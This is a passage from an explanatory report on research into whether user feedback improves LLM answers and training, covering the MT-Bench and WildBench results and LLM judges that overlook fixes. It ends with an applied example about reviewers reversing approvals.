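| Mistral, LMSYS | 5.87 / 5.86 | 49.0 / 41.5 |
| Mistral, WildChat | 5.77 / 6.32 | 51.7 / 31.8 |

On MT-Bench, a set of 80 shorter questions, the complaints helped in three of four cases and made no difference in the other. On the harder WildBench, they made the model worse every time. Liu and colleagues suggest that WildBench requests are already clear, and that a model trained to guess at unspoken wishes may follow clear instructions less closely.

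Criticism wasn't a reliable way to choose training examples either. When GPT-4o-mini answered from scratch, training on criticised conversations beat training on random ones in two of four comparisons on MT-Bench (Liu and colleagues count three) and in none on WildBench. But nobody checked whether the complaints were fair, so these comparisons don't test the kind of review Priya's company would do.

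#### Evidence that the graders missed the improvement

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) argue in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* that user feedback is useful but that LLM judges fail to detect its usefulness. They asked models to revise answers that users had criticised in real conversations, with and without the user's feedback, and had another LLM decide whether each revision resolved the user's complaint. The larger model, Gemini 3 Flash, resolved 89% of complaints with feedback and 70% without it. The smaller model, Qwen3-8B, resolved 53% with feedback and 26% without it.

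Then they showed both revisions to a judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, and asked which was better. They looked only at cases where only the revision with feedback had resolved the complaint. The judge preferred that revision in 34% of these cases for the larger model and 54% for the smaller one. In the rest, it preferred the other revision or called a tie. Further tests suggested that the judge gave too much weight to changes of style, and that models are worse at judging problems they can't fix without help.

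The results from real conversations have serious limits. A revision counted as successful if it did what the feedback asked, even if the user was wrong. This favours the model that had read the feedback. Don-Yehiya and colleagues call this measure an approximation. When people checked a sample of its verdicts, agreement was weak (kappa of 0.24). The 34% and 54% figures depend on the same verdicts, so in some of those cases the judge may have been right.

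The researchers had also removed feedback that a model judged to reflect only one person's wishes, as when someone asks for a pasta recipe and later says it should be vegan. They kept the 47.9% that the model judged to apply to everyone who might ask the same question. A human checker agreed with 86% of a sample of these judgments. A developer who used all of the feedback would probably get worse results.

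The evidence is firmer for answers that the researchers damaged on purpose, for example by swapping cause and effect. They knew what was wrong with each answer, and people's checks agreed well with the model's verdicts (kappa 0.81). Feedback again raised the success rate, from 86% to 96% for the larger model and from 43% to 78% for the smaller one. When only the revision made with feedback fixed the damage, the judge preferred it in 55% of cases for the larger model and 81% for the smaller. The judge therefore does overlook some fixes, though possibly fewer than the results from real conversations suggest.

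This doesn't overturn Liu and colleagues' training results. Don-Yehiya and colleagues revised individual answers and didn't train a model, although they expect the benefit to carry over to training. A complaint can show what is wrong with one answer without teaching a model how to answer the next question. GPT-4 may have undervalued some improvements in the earlier study, but it was grading answers to new questions, and nobody has shown that a better grader would reverse the losses on WildBench. Both studies are compatible with using feedback to find and fix particular mistakes while getting training labels elsewhere.

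#### Asking for a reason

Even a complaint that doesn't say what is wrong can help a model fix its answer. Don-Yehiya and colleagues gave the models different amounts of feedback on some of the damaged answers. The smaller model fixed 49% with no feedback, 60% when told only that something was wrong, 66% when told what was wrong and 81% when told how to fix it. The larger model's results rose in the same order, from 86% to 96%.

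When Tom reverses an approval, he says only that something is wrong. Reviewers would learn more from a reason, but requiring one would add work to every reversal, and he already makes too few. The software could let him reverse the approval with one click and then offer an optional comment box. Reviewers should record their own answer before they read his comment. If it says that one of Maya's guests never turned up, they can then check that fact, which wasn't on the claim, and Priya can decide whether the form should have asked for it.
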